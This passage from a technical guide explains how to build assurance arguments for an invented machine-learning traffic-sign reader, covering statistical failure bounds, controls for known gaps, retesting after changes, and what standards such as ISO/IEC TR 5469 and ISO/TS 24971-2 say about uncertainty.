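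If even one failure of the component would be unacceptable, the steps have to be much smaller. By the earlier formula, after n demands without a failure, the chance of completing another m without one is about n/(n + m). To keep that chance at 90%, each step can add only a ninth of the number of demands completed so far. Increasing the total tenfold would then take 22 steps.

A limit on exposure also requires a way to withdraw the component quickly. If the developers can switch off the sign reader in every car within an hour, 10,000 cars will pass about 17,000 more signs after the decision to withdraw it. If owners have to bring their cars to a garage, and do so after 30 days on average, the cars will pass 12 million.

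## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, and for how long

Whoever decides whether the sign reader goes into service needs more than a failure rate. An *assurance argument* is a written argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a component is acceptable for a stated use. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety functions, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It treats any threshold, such as a limit on estimated uncertainty, as part of an overall assurance argument. That argument must also meet general criteria for acceptable risk, such as that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

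### An argument with its gaps written in

A first draft for the invented sign reader might run as follows:

- The claim is that version 1.0 dangerously misreads fewer than 1 sign in 1,000 within its operating domain.
- The evidence is a test on 5,000 signs without a dangerous failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.00092 at 99% confidence.
- The assumptions are that the test signs resemble a random draw from customers' driving, that the labels are right and that the software stays frozen.

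Most developers would write that much. They also need to list what they do not know, which they can copy from their uncertainty register, and name a control for each gap.

| Known gap | Number available | Control | Why it should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions nobody listed | None | The limit rises by at most 20 km/h after one sign | It acts on the output, whatever caused the error |
| Signs the requirements do not mention | None | The car holds its current limit and asks the driver if the map shows no such sign | The map does not depend on the camera |
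| Mistakes that labeller and component share | None until someone checks | Comparison with the road authority's register | The register does not come from the pictures |
| Changes after release | None before release | Random audits, and a remote switch-off within an hour | Audits sample the roads as they are now |

The last column matters most. If the only reason to trust a control is that it worked in the conditions tested, it does not address a gap about untested conditions. If the developers have no control for a gap, they should leave the cell empty so that whoever approves the release can see what they are accepting.

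### How sure to be of the argument

Writers of safety arguments often put the reasons for believing the evidence in a second document, the confidence argument. They use the safety argument to explain why a misread sign is unlikely to cause a crash, and the confidence argument to explain why the test should be trusted, for instance because two people labelled every sign independently. An assessor can decide where an item belongs by imagining it removed. Removing the 20 km/h cap would make the car more dangerous, whereas removing the second labeller would only leave people knowing less about how dangerous it is. Keeping the two arguments separate stops developers from presenting extensive labelling records as a substitute for a missing safeguard.

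Researchers disagree about whether confidence in an argument can have a number. Littlewood and Strigini wanted assessors to express it as a probability, and a number can show where the weakness lies. Suppose the sign reader's failure probability is 0.00092 if the assumptions hold and 0.01 if they do not, and an assessor is 95% sure that they hold. The average is

0.95 × 0.00092 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0014

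which is above the target. Even a component that never failed under the assumptions would still have an average of 0.0005, so the next month's work should go into checking the assumptions.

Rueß and Burton's warning about implausible results applies when assessors combine many such judgements. An assessor who habitually gives each assumption 95% and multiplies the figures gets 77% for five assumptions and 60% for ten, so splitting the same doubts into more assumptions makes the argument look worse. Averaging can make the argument look too strong. Nine assumptions at 99% and one at 10% average 90%, although the argument fails if the tenth is false. The individual judgements help assessors find the weakest assumption, but a single total is poor grounds for approving a release because it depends so much on how the assessor divided the argument and combined the parts.

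### The decision about rain

The first assumption is the weakest in the example. If heavy rain makes up 20% of real use instead of the 5% in the test, the bound is 0.0037, almost four times the target. The developers have three ways to respond.

| Response | Meets the target if | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test more in rain | About 670 more signs in heavy rain bring no dangerous failure | Delay, and a real chance of failing the test |
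| Exclude heavy rain | The rain sensor misses no more than about 23% of signs in heavy rain | Drivers read up to a fifth of the signs unaided |
| In rain, use the lower of the map's limit and the reader's | The map catches at least 73% of the reader's dangerous misreadings in rain | The car is too slow where the map's limit is too low |

More testing is the most direct response, and it takes little driving. At 40 signs an hour, a car encounters 670 signs in 17 hours of heavy rain, though the developers should spread those hours over many storms. If the component dangerously misreads 1 rainy sign in 1,000, it has a 51% chance of getting through all 670 without a dangerous misreading. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 6,400. Testing 670 signs also leaves no margin, since the bound would miss the target if rain made up 21% of real use instead of 20%.

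Excluding rain works with test results the developers already have, because the 4,750 dry signs give a bound of 0.00097. ISO's *Medical devices*, the final draft of a guide to machine-learning risks, similarly allows a manufacturer to restrict a device's intended use if it performs differently for some groups of patients. The car maker still needs evidence about the rain sensor, but if the sensor detected all of 18 separate downpours, that would show with 99% confidence that it misses no more than 23% of downpours.

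The map is the hardest of the three to support with a test. To show that it catches 73% of the dangerous misreadings in rain, the developers would need at least 15 such misreadings, all caught by the map, and they have none. They could argue instead that rain doesn't alter a map, and that a map usually wrong on 1 sign in 100 is unlikely to be wrong on more than a quarter of the signs that rain obscures. That is plausible except at roadworks, where the map's errors and the misreadings share a cause. The 20 km/h cap can't replace the map in this calculation, because the target is for the number of misreadings rather than the harm they cause.

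The developers should release the sign reader for use outside heavy rain and keep it running in heavy rain with the car ignoring its output. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would record an average of about 8,000 signs a day in heavy rain. The developers can choose a sample size in advance, label that many signs drawn at random from many storms, and add heavy rain to the operating domain if the sample contains no dangerous failures. Until then, the claim must include the words "outside heavy rain", and the approval should state that its margin is only 0.00003.

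### Changes after which the evidence expires

An approval covers one version in one set of surroundings. Some changes cancel nearly all the evidence and others only a part of it.

| Change | What no longer holds | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced model | Failure bound, calibration, monitor thresholds | Everything about the component, on signs not used in training; limits such as the cap stay valid |
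| New camera or other data source | The resemblance between test pictures and real ones | Failures, calibration and input monitors, on data from the new source |
| New country or region | The mix of conditions, the sign designs, the map | Every condition whose share rises, all new signs, and the map |
| Changed prompt for a language-model agent | Results on any task, including ones the change was not meant to affect | The full set of tasks, several runs each, with rule violations counted |
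| New or changed tool for an agent | Permissions and the response to tool failures | Tasks that use the tool, simulated faults in it, the limits on its actions, and a sample of other tasks |
| Changed system around the component | The definition of a dangerous failure, and the time available for a fallback | The chain from error to harm, and the handover |
| Review date, with no known change | The assumption that the world has stayed the same | The mix of conditions in recent logs, and the audit results |

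A change to the surrounding system is easy to overlook because the component and its inputs stay the same. In an example from TR 5469, a model estimates how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If someone speeds the machine up, the distances the model learned become too short, although its sensor readings look no different. Firms that rent a language model may also not be told when the provider updates it. They can ask for a fixed version, or run a small set of known tasks every day and treat the model as new if the results shift without explanation.

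Retesting a new version in full takes at least 4,603 fresh labelled signs. Developers can save labels by running the old and new versions side by side and labelling only the signs on which they disagree. When the new version fails, either the old one gave the same wrong reading or the two disagreed, so

P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(new fails and the two disagree)

Outside heavy rain, the first term is at most 0.00097, which leaves 0.00003 for the second. To show at 99% confidence that the second term is that small, the developers need about 150,000 different signs, with none on which the versions disagree and the new one is dangerously wrong. If the versions disagree on 1 sign in 200, people have to label only about 750 signs. The two bounds together guarantee only 98% confidence, so the developers would need a larger dry test of the old version to meet the target at 99%. Every further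 update adds another term, and after a few updates a full test is due.

Restoring the previous version is the usual remedy for a bad update, and it also needs preparation. The ISO draft recommends that manufacturers simulate the rollback and verify that the restored version performs as specified. It also says that, if retraining is necessary to manage risk, the risk management plan should state what triggers it and how often someone checks for the trigger. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a certification organisation's review of the published guide, treats the omission of these points from a plan as the first gap to close.

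### What standards ask about uncertainty that has no number

The most concrete rule is in the ISO draft guidance for medical devices, under which a manufacturer who cannot estimate the probability of harm should estimate the risk from the severity of the harm alone. This resembles counting every demand in unknown conditions as a dangerous failure. The rule is cautious and directs effort towards controls that make errors less harmful. But it ranks a fatal error that might happen daily the same as one that might happen once a century, so a long list of severe risks has no obvious order.

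ISO (2026) published the final guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June and excluded devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF considers that boundary blurred because some devices use a language model only to sort cases into a few classes. NSF also finds that the guide names problems such as sample size and thresholds for detecting drift but rarely explains how to measure them. A manufacturer can therefore follow every clause and still be unable to defend the figures it chooses for them.

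TR 5469 is informative, so nobody has to comply with it. According to the report, complex and incompletely defined surroundings create a new type of uncertainty that current functional safety assessments do not cover. It also states that testing cannot give a hard upper limit on an error rate, only a confidence interval that holds if the test data are similar enough to the data in use. It suggests including rare, high-impact events in the input data in proportion to their risk, not their frequency. This helps developers find failures, but they must reweight the results, as with rain, before quoting a failure rate.

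The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, and extra methods can fill the gaps for Class II. For Class III, no known methods could reduce the risk enough when the report came out. A later clause mentions statistical evidence as part of the justification for Class III technology, but an assessor should not read this as permission to deploy the technology based on a confidence interval alone.

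A successor series, TS 22440, is meant to go further. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to the German standards body's entry for the project (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). Part 2 will contain guidance, and its proposal describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*). Part 3, a set of examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*).

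The planned TS 25223 deals with uncertainty itself. According to IEC's proposal, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, training data often cannot represent the whole intended domain, and situations will occur that development covered poorly. The proposed remedy is better uncertainty estimates, and the outline has no separate clause for uncertainty that cannot be estimated. The ISO/IEC catalogue entry of the same title lists the project at an early stage, reached in August 2024, so nobody can yet claim to comply with it.

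Two other documents address the gap more directly, though neither is binding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and to consider ways to track risks that have no metric yet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), anticipates that applicants may be unable to examine a model's inner workings in enough detail and may need to supervise its function to reduce the remaining risk. The table of gaps and controls above would be a starting point for following both documents.

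#### Ladkin's criticism of TR 5469

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that TR 5469 takes too narrow a view of AI. The passage he quotes describes a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that queries it, for instance to make a prediction. He contrasts this with a NASA F-15 whose neural network helped the pilot keep control when some of the aircraft's control surfaces were not working. In such a system the network is part of the controller, so its commands move the aircraft and change what the sensors measure next, and a wrong command can do harm directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469's considerations do not apply as they stand to adaptive control.

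The published text of TR 5469 words that passage differently and partly meets the objection. In it, the knowledge is in parameters learned from data, the model computes an output from them, and safety depends on both. A controller's learned weights therefore do not count as ordinary software. His point about feedback still stands. According to a note in the report, its diagram of an AI system omits feedback loops, and the example classification allows learning during use only where the AI has no effect on the safety function.

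A failure rate measured on recorded pictures doesn't carry over to a network that is steering an aircraft. If the network makes an error, the aircraft drifts, and the next picture is one that a well-steered aircraft would never have taken. Developers therefore have to test the network while it steers, first in a simulator, and count each run, rather than each picture, as one demand. Ladkin would require an adaptive controller to be accurate on all inputs in its operational envelope. That requirement is clear, but no finite test can show that a controller meets it.

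### When no bound is defensible

Developers may want to use the sign reader in snow without having tested it there or knowing how often it would fail. One argument for refusing is that nobody can weigh a benefit against a risk of unknown size. Class III in TR 5469 amounts to the same judgement. The harm could also be large before anyone reacts, because every car in the fleet runs the same software and would make the same mistake at the same time, while human drivers' mistakes are more spread out. The people at risk also include pedestrians who gain nothing from the component.

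One argument for accepting a component is that refusing it can also harm people. If the sign reader stays off in heavy rain, a driver has to read the signs through the same rain. A human can also make matters worse, as in TR 5469's example of a driver who hasn't noticed black ice and takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully. ISO requires manufacturers to weigh the remaining risk of a medical device against its benefits, so a diagnostic tool with a considerable error rate may be acceptable where patients would otherwise get no diagnosis.

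This second case is a good reason to relax the target, but the developers still need a bound. Suppose drivers without a sign reader adopt too high a limit on 1 sign in 100 in heavy rain. The sign reader's 250 clean signs in rain give a bound of 0.018, which is above the drivers' rate of 0.01 and so doesn't show that the sign reader is better. Showing that it is better at 99% confidence takes 459 clean signs, so the developers need 209 more, compared with 670 more for the original target. They also have to compare a driver alone with a driver who has a sign reader, because the second driver may look at the signs less.

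If the developers cannot put a bound on the component's error rate, they cannot support a claim that it errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, or that it does better than a human. They should refuse ordinary deployment, particularly if an error could kill someone and no control would limit the harm. A small trial can be justified where the existing alternative is very bad, as in a clinic without a specialist, provided the patients consent and a doctor can still reverse the decision. The organisers must use the trial to collect the missing evidence, and should write down in advance how many serious errors will end it.
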